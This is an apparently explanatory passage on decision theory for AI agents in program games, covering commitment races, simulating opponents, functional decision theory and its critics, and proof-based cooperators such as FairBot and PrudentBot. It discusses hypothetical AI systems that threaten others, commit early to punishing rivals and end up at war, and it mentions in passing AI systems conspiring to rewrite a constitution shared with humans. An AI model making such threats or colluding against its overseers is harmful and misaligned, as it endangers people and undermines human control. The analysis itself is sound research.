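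The human doesn't understand the agent in any detail, but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply, since any larger number would leave it with nothing. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Writing 10 would be risky for the human, because the agent would then earn nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

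Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev, but the participant who seems to be Dai wrote that he had devised it himself. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at prediction. Their critics in the discussion of fairness were less troubled by this. One of them said that this happens when agents respond to one another, and that in some games a player that becomes too rational gives the others a reason to remove it.

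The simulator does badly in all these examples, but its opponent doesn't always benefit. In the number game, the simulated player gains what the simulator loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both lose, because the simulated player defects only to avoid getting 0. It would cooperate if it could count on the simulator to do the same.

### Moving logically first

Dai's example of the stronger agent came up in a discussion of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky had recently outlined. Both described the simulated player as moving "logically first", meaning that the other agent works out the simulated player's decision and then responds to it. A simulator that responds to what it finds is therefore moving second, even if it acts earlier in time.

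Yudkowsky at first thought that moving second was always a disadvantage. His example was Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver can throw the steering wheel out of the window and rely on the other to respond sensibly, the other has to swerve. Yudkowsky did not think this meant that strong reasoners must lose. He argued that a rational agent should never regret having more computing power, because it can always use less, and that any theory implying such regret must contain a mistake. He also took the fact that both players want to move first as a sign that neither will manage it.

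Dai answered that an agent can't easily gain an advantage by using less computing power. Opponents that reason the same way may also decide to use less, and an opponent that can't simulate the agent can't confirm that the agent is holding back. An agent that really is weak has the advantage without doing anything, as long as its opponent knows it is weak. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners".

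Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant, because simple problems need very little of it and an agent too weak to model its opponent couldn't apply timeless decision theory at all. He also thought an agent can choose what to respond to, and should respond to offers it wants to encourage and ignore most threats. He granted that a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it does move logically first, though it can't adapt to anything. But someone chose what to write on the cardboard, and if they wrote "D" because they expected others to give way, they were responding to those others. He conceded that his theory had no proper account of logical order and thought this gap might be the real issue.

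Other participants found games in which moving second is better. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate the opponent always wins. In a negotiation where neither side is sure of the fair price, each may prefer the other to name a figure first. Learning the other player's action hurts the simulator only in games where the other player can exploit the simulator's predictable response or has to protect itself against it. These games include the prisoner's dilemma and most bargaining over how to divide the gains from cooperation.

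### Races to commit

If the player that moves logically first does better, every player has a reason to settle its own decision before learning about anyone else's. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that this could end very badly. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how they came to face their options. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat because giving in then has better expected consequences than resisting. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. Among agents like this, whichever commits first can largely control what the others do.

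"First" again doesn't refer to clock time, because each agent learns about the others at its own pace. An agent yields to the commitments it has discovered so far, so one that hasn't looked yet has nothing to yield to. Simulating an opponent is therefore risky, because it may reveal a commitment that the agent would rather not have known about.

The agents would all be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. Commitments made in ignorance can conflict, as when both drivers throw away their steering wheels, or when both players in the number game write 9 and get nothing. Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard mathematical definitions of a fair division, but they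 sometimes give different answers. When the systems meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they end up at war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems may fail to foresee this, because the race pushes them to commit before they have thought enough, when they may be less wise than they will later become. He isn't much reassured by the rarity of costly fights among humans, because a person can't easily become incapable of backing down, while an AI system could do so by changing its code, and others could read the code and believe the commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness* also warns that early AI systems might rush to become updateless for strategic advantage, and adopt a version that copes badly when they later discover possibilities they had never considered. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is large.

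### Choosing a policy before simulating

An agent can protect itself by deciding in advance how it will respond to whatever it learns. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case of blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that chooses the best action given what it has already observed will pay. A researcher who can predict this releases the virus. An agent can instead compare policies, which are rules that assign an action to each thing it might observe. This agent sees that a policy of refusing leads the researcher not to release the virus, so it adopts that policy.

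The agent in the number game follows updateless decision theory, so it already chooses policies in this way, yet it still ends up with $1. Its policies cover only what it observes, and it computes the result of a simulation rather than observing it, just as it would compute the sum of two numbers. It therefore takes such results into account while it is still choosing its policy. An agent that could also set aside what it has computed would be "logically updateless", but nobody has found a satisfactory general way to build one.

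*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* offers a workaround in which the agent chooses a policy early and applies it later. The agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, chooses a policy using these rough beliefs, then runs the inductor for much longer and applies the policy to the improved beliefs. In Drescher's problem, the agent doesn't yet know the prediction when it chooses its policy, so it can still see that a policy of taking one box is associated with a full box. The predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent will pick, and fills the box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only one, the agent can even pick a policy of taking one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes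 otherwise.

For the prisoner's dilemma, the post suggests that agents of this kind might end up close to NicerBot, which bases its probability of cooperating on its opponent's. Simulating the opponent to the end then does no harm, because the agent no longer works out the best reply to the action it learns.

The post calls the method "a dirty trick" because it depends on when the agent chooses its policy. An agent that chooses too early has beliefs too crude to support a sensible policy, while one that chooses too late already knows the fact it needed to ignore. An earlier choice covers more cases but takes longer to produce reasonable policies. The post gives no rule for finding the right moment and doesn't settle what happens when two agents choose at different stages. The agent must also keep the policy it chose, even if further thought would have led to a better one. Choosing a policy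 in this way is still a commitment, so agents that adopt the method may end up in the race that Kokotajlo describes.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a way for an agent to respond to a commitment it already knows about. Suppose the agent considers an equal split of $10 fair, and its opponent demands $9. Always accepting would invite such demands, but always refusing would leave both with nothing whenever someone makes one. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept with a probability just low enough that the opponent would do better by asking for a fair share, which it would be certain to get. Here that probability is slightly under 5/9, so the opponent would average slightly less than $9 × 5/9 = $5.

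In the number game, the agent accepts a demand by writing whatever is left, and refuses it by writing 5, which takes the total above 10. The rule gives these results:

| Opponent writes | Agent accepts with probability just under | Agent's average payoff, about |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 | $3.33 |
| 7 | 5/7 | $2.14 |
| 8 | 5/8 | $1.25 |
| 9 | 5/9 | $0.56 |

The opponent averages just under $5 in every row. In a fuller version, the agent reduces the probability by a little more as the demand grows, so that larger demands earn strictly less than smaller ones.

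The rule is much milder than resolving to punish bullies. If one side thinks $5 is fair and the other sincerely believes it deserves $6, they still reach a deal about five times in six. The same reasoning applies to Chicken. Suppose each driver loses 100 points in a crash, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5 while the other loses 1, and both get 0 if both swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves gives each an average of 2. If the other driver has committed to going straight, the agent can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than with the coin toss. The agent averages about −4, far better than the certain crash if it never swerved.

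An agent that follows this rule has no reason to fear learning the demand, because its response depends only on what the demand is and not on who committed first. But it must keep following the rule after it learns the demand. If the demand is $9, the agent could accept and get $1 for certain, while following the rule earns it 56 cents on average. The rule therefore helps only an agent that can bind itself to following it.

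The rule also deters only opponents that adjust their demands to the response they expect. In the discussion of *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post that applies the rule to threats, one commenter suggested that opponents would send a "boulder" to make the offer, meaning a representative with no authority to change the terms, like customer service staff whose job is to send people away empty-handed. The post's author replied that an agent can refuse to make decisions in a way that rewards boulders. This works against an opponent that is still considering whether to send one, but not against opponents that committed long ago, perhaps because they feared losing bargaining power if they first learned how others would respond. Those opponents gain nothing from an agent that follows the rule, but the agent still has to deal with them and does poorly.

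The agent must also know the opponent's payoffs and have some idea of what is fair to do the calculation. Dai, who has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, wrote that he doesn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning from a particular game into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural issue he can't resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have.

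### Where a simulation would have to stop

An agent that can reliably bind itself to a policy can safely simulate its opponent for as long as it likes. The case for stopping early therefore applies to agents that can't bind themselves this way and will act on whatever they know when they choose. Slepnev noted that the existing formal versions of updateless decision theory did not specify when to stop thinking. An agent might even prove that using the result of a long calculation would cost it money, and still be unable to disregard that result.

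The simplest stopping rule is for an agent not to simulate the other side at all until it has made its own commitment, as *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and retreated to the weaker claim that the scheme might keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. This rule also defeats the purpose of the simulation, because an agent that knows nothing about its opponent can't distinguish another LDT agent from DefectBot.

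A useful rule would let the agent learn only how its opponent's choice depends on its own. If all it knows is that the opponent will cooperate if the agent does and defect otherwise, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it has a reason to cooperate. If it instead knows that the opponent will cooperate, it expects 3 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, and that reason disappears, even though both facts may be true of the same opponent. With some opponents, learning how they choose also reveals their action. Anyone who reads CooperateBot's single instruction learns its action at once, but this is harmless because that action never depended on anyone else's. A reciprocating opponent's action isn't determined until the agent has chosen its own.

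The agent would have to fix the stopping point before the simulation begins. If it decides during the simulation which results are safe to see, the decision depends on those results, and an opponent can exploit this just as it could exploit a response to the action itself. The opponent must also be able to tell that the agent will stop. Dai's objection to holding back computing power applies here too, because an opponent that suspects the agent of running the simulation to the end will defect as before.

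Stopping the simulation early is also risky, because the opponent's program could reciprocate in every step the agent examines and still contain a final instruction to defect. Running the simulation to the end would expose that instruction, but it would also show the agent the action it was trying not to learn.

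## What a clean decision procedure is

An agent that stops simulating its opponent before the simulation produces an action has to judge the opponent by its reasoning, so it needs a standard for which reasoning to accept. Loosely, a decision procedure is "clean" if it depends on the other agent's choice in a known way, with no hidden exceptions. This definition can be made precise in at least four ways, which classify some familiar programs differently. None of the agents described so far is clean in all four senses.

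### The one-argument condition

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, gave the narrowest reading. His theory works only if the agent can treat the other's decision as a function of the agent's own choice alone. The predictor in Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because its action depends only on whether it expects the agent to take one box or both.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only four functions can map the agent's choice to the opponent's. The opponent can always cooperate, always defect, copy the agent's choice or do the opposite. An agent that knows which of these it faces can look up its best reply, which is to cooperate with a copier and defect against the others.

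But an agent that reasons this way doesn't meet the condition. CooperateBot and the copier both cooperate with it, yet it defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with the copier. Its choice depends on which of the four functions its opponent follows, so it could follow any of 2⁴ = 16 rules. When two such agents meet, neither faces one of the four functions. An agent built to respond to all 16 rules could itself follow any of 2¹⁶ = 65,536, and so on without end. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to resolve this regress in general.

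He made an exception for symmetrical problems, where each agent can expect the other's action to match its own, as in Rapoport's argument. One commenter objected that identical strategies don't guarantee identical actions, since two copies that each toss a coin will act differently half the time. Neither copy has a reason to toss a coin in the prisoner's dilemma, though, because two coin-tossers average 2 points each and two cooperators get 3.

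Symmetry helps less when the agents have different options or when there are many of them. Yudkowsky described a puzzle from the economist Robin Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer half the pie to the four left out and keep a quarter each. All six members of the new majority gain, but another pair can break it up in the same way. Hanson suggested that this instability would stop AI systems from conspiring to rewrite a constitution they shared with humans, but Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on it.

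### Treating programs that act alike in the same way

In a second sense, a clean agent responds only to what its opponent does, not to how the opponent's program is written. If two programs return the same action against every possible opponent, the agent must treat them the same. CliqueBot fails this test because it checks whether its opponent's program is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that such agents defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. ε-grounded FairBot passes because it uses only the action its opponent returns.

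An agent can pass without comparing two programs. This matters because, as *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* points out, no general method exists for deciding whether two programs compute the same function.

More surprisingly, an LDT agent can fail. Suppose it meets a program that copies whatever its opponent does, and the agent cooperates. Now add a line that makes the program cooperate with this particular agent whatever the agent does, and leave its behavior toward everyone else unchanged. The two programs return the same action against every opponent, including this agent. But the agent can read the new line and see that it will get cooperation regardless, so it defects. The programs differ only in what they would have done if the agent had chosen otherwise, which a list of their actual outputs doesn't show.

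### Subjunctive dependence

On the third reading, a clean agent follows logical decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the most explicit version in *Functional Decision Theory*, and call the relation that distinguishes the two programs subjunctive dependence. Two systems' behaviour subjunctively depends on a function if both compute it, as Arbital's calculators on Earth and Mars do.

Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows, the number he writes also depends on the sum. A coincidental match is not dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

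A functional decision theory (FDT) agent has beliefs P, a graph G of which things depend on which, and observations x. Writing V for the value of the outcome and E for its expected value, the agent returns the action a that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

In words, the agent takes each action in turn and supposes that its decision function returns that action when given these inputs. It updates everything in its model that depends on the function's output, including what its copies do and what accurate predictors expect, and holds everything else fixed. It then calculates the expected payoff. After doing this for every action, it picks the one with the highest expected payoff. A CDT agent instead maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]. It supposes only that it physically performs the action, and changes only what that action causes.

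In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the FDT agent expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. The CDT agent uses the same probability that the box is full in both calculations, so taking both always looks $1,000 better.

The formula needs the graph as an input, and nobody has shown how to construct it in general. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out these dependencies from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky acknowledged that his account was incomplete for computations that reason about other computations without simulating them exactly. This gap applies to two AI systems that inspect each other but stop before the simulation is complete.

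### Cooperating without being exploited

The last reading requires that the agent, however it reasons, cooperates with some opponents because of what they are like and is unexploitable in Barasz and colleagues' sense, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects. ε-grounded FairBot narrowly fails because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. An LDT agent passes only if it is certain about its opponent. If it assigns probability 0.9 to a match, it cooperates, even though by its own estimate it meets a defector one time in ten.

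The table applies the four readings to five agents, assuming that the CDT and LDT agents want only their own points.

| | Choice depends only on the other's choice | Treats programs that act alike in the same way | Follows LDT | Cooperates conditionally and is unexploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Trivially, as a constant | Trivially | No | No, anyone can exploit it |
| **DefectBot** | Trivially, as a constant | Trivially | No | No, it never cooperates |
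| **CliqueBot** | No, it depends on the text | No | No | Yes |
| **CDT agent** | Trivially, it always defects | Trivially | No | No, it never cooperates |
| **LDT agent** | Only in special cases such as symmetry | Not always | Yes | Yes, if it is certain about its opponent |

The constant programs satisfy the one-argument condition only because a constant is technically a function, and even the loose definition excludes them.

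CliqueBot satisfies only the last reading, which shows how little that reading helps an agent decide whether to cooperate. Being unexploitable protects CliqueBot but not its opponent. An agent that cooperated with CliqueBot because it is unexploitable would get 0 unless that agent was an exact copy. The LDT reading is more useful because it explains why an opponent would cooperate in return, but it relies on the most disputed theory.

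### LDT agents and the cooperation rock

Soares argued in 2022 that following LDT doesn't make an agent nice to other LDT agents, using the rock marked "cooperate" from Arbital's introduction. An LDT agent defects against the rock, and it also takes both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where someone filled the boxes without predicting anything. It takes one box in the original problem only because the contents depend on its choice. That dependence can be weak, since with prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, taking one box is better as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

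Arbital uses a case called Parfit's hitchhiker to distinguish LDT from the Golden Rule. A selfish driver who reads faces well finds a selfish traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. A traveller who would refuse to pay once in the city can't hide this, so the driver leaves. An LDT traveller pays despite being selfish, because the same decision determines both what the driver sees in the desert and what the traveller does in the city.

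Soares qualifies the point about the rock with an example that resembles Oesterheld's ladder of programs. Suppose that a tenth of an LDT agent's possible opponents are rocks, and that the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that defects against rocks averages 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 points, while one that cooperates with everybody gets 3, so the LDT agent cooperates with the rock. Defecting against rocks would score higher only if they made up more than 2/3 of its possible opponents. How an LDT agent treats an opponent therefore depends on which others it thinks it might have met, and seeing an agent cooperate with a rock doesn't show that it isn't an LDT agent.

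### A sensible theory that defects against itself

Two agents may fail to cooperate even if they share a theory that looks reasonable. In 2012, Patrick LaVictoire, one of Barasz's co-authors, gave the example of a program he called Not Quite Timeless Decision Theory. It works out how its opponent would act against a program that always cooperates and against one that always defects, then takes whichever action would do better.

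The program gets good results in several cases. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and defects against CooperateBot and DefectBot. It also cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot when ε is small, because always cooperating then earns more than always defecting.

When two copies meet, though, each works out that the other defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot. Cooperating therefore appears to earn 0 and defecting 1, so both defect. Each copy correctly predicts how the other treats those two simple programs, but neither copy is one of them. The same substitution can fail differently in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor can analyse the two simple programs but not the program making the substitution, it may leave the opaque box empty. The program then takes only that box and gets nothing.

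LaVictoire first added a check that the opponent would act towards the program itself as it does towards the simple one. This prevents exploitation, but two copies of the program still defect against each other. He then let the program consider all four functions from the one-argument condition, instead of only the two constant ones. A copy of the improved program cooperates with a copier, for the same reason it takes one box, so copying is the best policy. Each program then has to confirm that the other will respond to it as it would to a copier. That confirmation is circular, and completing it requires a theorem about proofs.

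LaVictoire warned that his main result was flawed as written, though he had found a fix. The improved program also accepts only the best deal its opponent would accept from a simple program. In games with several possible deals, two copies whose best deals differ reach none of them.

An agent trying to verify its opponent can't tell from good results against simple test programs how the opponent's procedure behaves against another agent using the same procedure. The original version seems careful and cooperates with FairBot, but it defects against itself, so two systems that certified each other as following it would each be certifying an opponent that defects.

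### Objections to the theory

Few academic philosophers have accepted functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, published his criticisms on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). The philosopher William MacAskill made further criticisms in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

Schwarz and MacAskill both think FDT gives bad advice to an agent that already knows its situation. In Schwarz's example, someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies that this agent is already being blackmailed. In MacAskill's example, an agent must choose between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100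 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected the agent to take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box, even though it can see the bomb.

Abram Demski, who works on this family of theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that a policy should be judged by how well it does on the probabilities that held before the prediction. A policy of taking the left box saves $100 in all but one case in 10²⁴. By that measure, the right box is better only if burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that these odds no longer matter to someone looking at the bomb. The same disagreement arises over Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair demands, because refusing a demand the agent has already heard also leaves it worse off.

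Defenders often reply that FDT agents end up richer. Schwarz answers that this depends on the environment, since somebody might reward CDT agents and punish FDT agents. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the point, and a defender responded that one can invent such an environment for any theory, so it counts against none of them. Schwarz also gives an example without punishment, in which a person is deciding whether to have children. They would be miserable as a parent but are glad to exist, and they believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. An FDT agent in this position has children, because if its decision function returned "no", its father would probably have had no children. It therefore has a worse life than a CDT agent in the same position.

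Another objection is that the formula can require the agent to suppose a contradiction. If the decision function returns "cooperate", its doing so is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns "defect" is supposing a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could conclude that defecting would earn it any payoff. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they regard the difficulty as technical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even when its falsity may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that defects, which is not a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change and concluded that the agent would still have to imagine that everyone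 who predicts its actual function predicts something different.

### Whether there is a fact about which procedure a system runs

Of MacAskill's objections, the most serious for the proposal is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same function in different notation if it means "positive". Nothing inside the machines determines which meaning is right. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs an agent's algorithm also depends on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor, so FDT gives no definite advice.

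He adds that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision function, the agent would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

Demski replied that other theories need such a fact too. Anyone who thinks that suffering depends on what computation a brain performs, for example, must assume there is a fact about which computation it performs. He agreed that an account would fail if it implied that everything computes everything, and that nobody has a satisfactory account yet. He also suggested treating the dependencies as part of an agent's subjective beliefs, like its probabilities, and pointed to simplified models in which the dependencies are well defined.

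The sign problem is less troubling in a program game than in MacAskill's example, because the rules specify which output counts as cooperation. But an LDT agent also has to decide whether some computation inside its opponent is a version of its own, and the rules don't specify how. Computer scientists have found this hard even for ordinary programs. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures the intuitive notion. Requiring identical code is too strict, as CliqueBot shows, but requiring only identical outputs is too coarse because, as *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025) notes, it equates a fast method with a much slower brute-force search. The 2025 paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

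A measure of distance between programs might suit an agent that only needs to know how likely its opponent's choice is to match its own. It would not be enough to show that the opponent has no exceptions, since two programs could be very close and still differ in the one line that matters. The behavioural reading avoids this problem because ε-grounded FairBot doesn't check whether its opponent is running the same procedure. However, this means it can't distinguish an opponent that reciprocates from one that always cooperates.

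MacAskill would instead use CDT to assess every kind of thing separately, including acts and characters. Defecting is then the right act in a prisoner's dilemma, but being a cooperator can be the right character to have if others can tell what sort of agent they face. Similarly, a developer who follows CDT has reason to submit a program that cooperates conditionally, because the choice of program causally affects the opponent's response. Philosophers who reject functional decision theory can therefore still expect some AI systems to behave as it recommends.

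### The procedure and the values behind it

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent as a decision algorithm combined with credences (its beliefs) and utilities (what it wants). The algorithm alone does not determine the other two. Two LDT agents with different goals apply the same algorithm to different inputs, so they may choose differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, they choose the same way if each wants only its own points, because swapping the players along with their goals leaves the game unchanged.

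An agent with a different decision procedure can also behave the same way if it has different values. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent cooperates with its twin if it cares about the twin's prison sentence as much as its own. In the game used here, it can care much less and still cooperate. Suppose the agent values the other player's points w times as much as its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting 4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 4w and defecting 1 + w. Cooperating is better in both cases when w is above 1/3. Such an agent cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, and in a simulation of a single game it would look the same as an LDT agent facing its copy.

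The opposite mistake, cooperating with an agent just because it follows LDT, is more dangerous. An LDT agent might want to finish as far ahead of its opponent as possible. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give it a lead of 0, so it has no reason to prefer cooperating even with an exact copy, and the slightest chance that the two choices differ makes defection better. A simulation could correctly show that this agent follows LDT, but anyone who cooperated with it for that reason would probably be defected against and receive a payoff of 0.

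## Proving cooperation instead of simulating it

An agent doesn't have to judge its opponent's theory or values if it can prove what the opponent will do. A proof about a program's output takes account of every instruction in the program, including a final one to defect, and an agent can find such a proof without running the program. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues describe, relies entirely on proofs of this kind:

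```
if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with me: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can express facts about programs and proofs because both can be encoded as numbers. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that its opponent does too. Like ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot can also safely learn the opponent's action first.

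FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, and two FairBots cooperate with each other. This last result is hard to predict because each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has a random draw, like ε-grounded FairBot's, that could make it cooperate without one. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes putting essentially the question of what two FairBots do to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, who discussed it in small groups for five minutes. About 95% expected both proof searches to fail and both programs to defect. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that both searches succeed and both programs cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

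### Löb's theorem

Let □P stand for the statement "Peano arithmetic has a proof of P", and write ⊢ P when it does have one. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove that P would be true if it had a proof of P, then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can already prove. This is surprising because □P → P seems to express only that the system's proofs are reliable, so one might expect the system to prove it for every P. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

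Löb's theorem is useful for FairBot because a proof that both programs cooperate would make them cooperate. Critch and colleagues compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy and mention a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. Smullyan used the theorem to argue that the cure must work.

### The derivation for two FairBots

Barasz and colleagues treat the two FairBots as different programs, so the argument doesn't depend on their being copies. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

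1. □A → B and □B → A. This follows from the code, since each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can get a proof of each part from it.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 4, with "A and B" as P.

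Peano arithmetic can prove each of the first four lines, as the theorem requires. It therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot finds the proof it searches for.

Most of the work happens in line 5, and Critch and colleagues explain how it avoids a regress. Let C be "both FairBots cooperate", and let Ψ be a sentence that refers to itself: "if Ψ is provable, then C". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists. The argument then runs as follows:

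- Suppose that Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof of C.
- By line 4, a proof of C makes C true. So if Ψ is provable, then C.
- But "if Ψ is provable, then C" is just Ψ, so the system has now proved Ψ.
- Since Ψ is provable, C follows.

Neither FairBot has to follow the other's search step by step. The self-reference in Ψ replaces the endless series of "A proves that B proves that A proves" that most people expect.

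The derivation uses no facts about the programs except those in line 1. Two FairBots, unlike two CliqueBots, can therefore differ in spacing or programming language and still cooperate. They can even use different formal systems, as long as both systems can prove everything in some shared system strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues also show that FairBot treats two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic can prove that they act alike against everyone, so it is nearly clean in the behavioural sense.

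### Searching for the right proof

One might expect a more trusting program to cooperate more easily. Critch and colleagues consider one that they call CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
if there is a proof that the opponent defects against me: defect
otherwise: cooperate
```

CupodBot, as later work calls it, never exploits anyone, because it defects only when there is a proof that its opponent defects. Yet two CupodBots defect against each other. The derivation for FairBot still works with "defects" in place of "cooperates". A proof that both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

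Oesterheld explained to Filan that if two programs each output A when they can prove that the other outputs A, and otherwise output B, both will output A, whether or not A is the better outcome. The programmer therefore has to make the programs search for a proof of the outcome the programmer wants.

Critch and colleagues extend the point to human institutions by analogy. Two organisations may cooperate only because neither knows enough about the other to predict defection. If they open their records to each other, each may become confident that the other will defect, and so defect too. Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions adopt policies more like FairBot's before they become transparent.

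### PrudentBot

Like ε-grounded FairBot, FairBot gives up a point by cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a real fault and give a facetious example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect their friends, and the cold virus could have mutated and put them in hospital but didn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, but nobody would infect their friends to return the favour.

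They therefore propose PrudentBot, which has an additional condition:

```
if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with me
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. CooperateBot fails the new condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and earns 4. FairBot meets the condition because Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot. The only other condition is the one PrudentBot shares with FairBot, and the derivation above shows that the two cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

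PrudentBot needs the stronger system because it has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists therefore also proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot do for itself. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both conditions, it would defect against copies of itself.

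Barasz and colleagues prove that programs of this type must check how the opponent treats a third program if they are to cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how the opponent treats the program itself. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does. The program can't distinguish the two, so it has to cooperate with both.

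The check can also lower PrudentBot's score. If an opponent reciprocates like FairBot, except that it cooperates with DefectBot, PrudentBot defects against it, the opponent defects in return, and each earns 1 instead of 3. More generally, no program does best against every opponent, because one can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program.

### Proving a conditional

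A simpler program searches for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Critch and colleagues named it CIMCIC, for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent".

```
if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates with me": cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

Oesterheld prefers to introduce the subject with CIMCIC because it can cooperate with its copy without Löb's theorem. When two copies meet, both halves of the conditional describe the same output, so the proof is trivial. The proof is only slightly harder if one copy has extra spaces. CIMCIC is also unexploitable. If it cooperates, the conditional and its first half are both true, so the opponent cooperates too. Critch and colleagues use Löb's theorem to show that CIMCIC also cooperates with FairBot.

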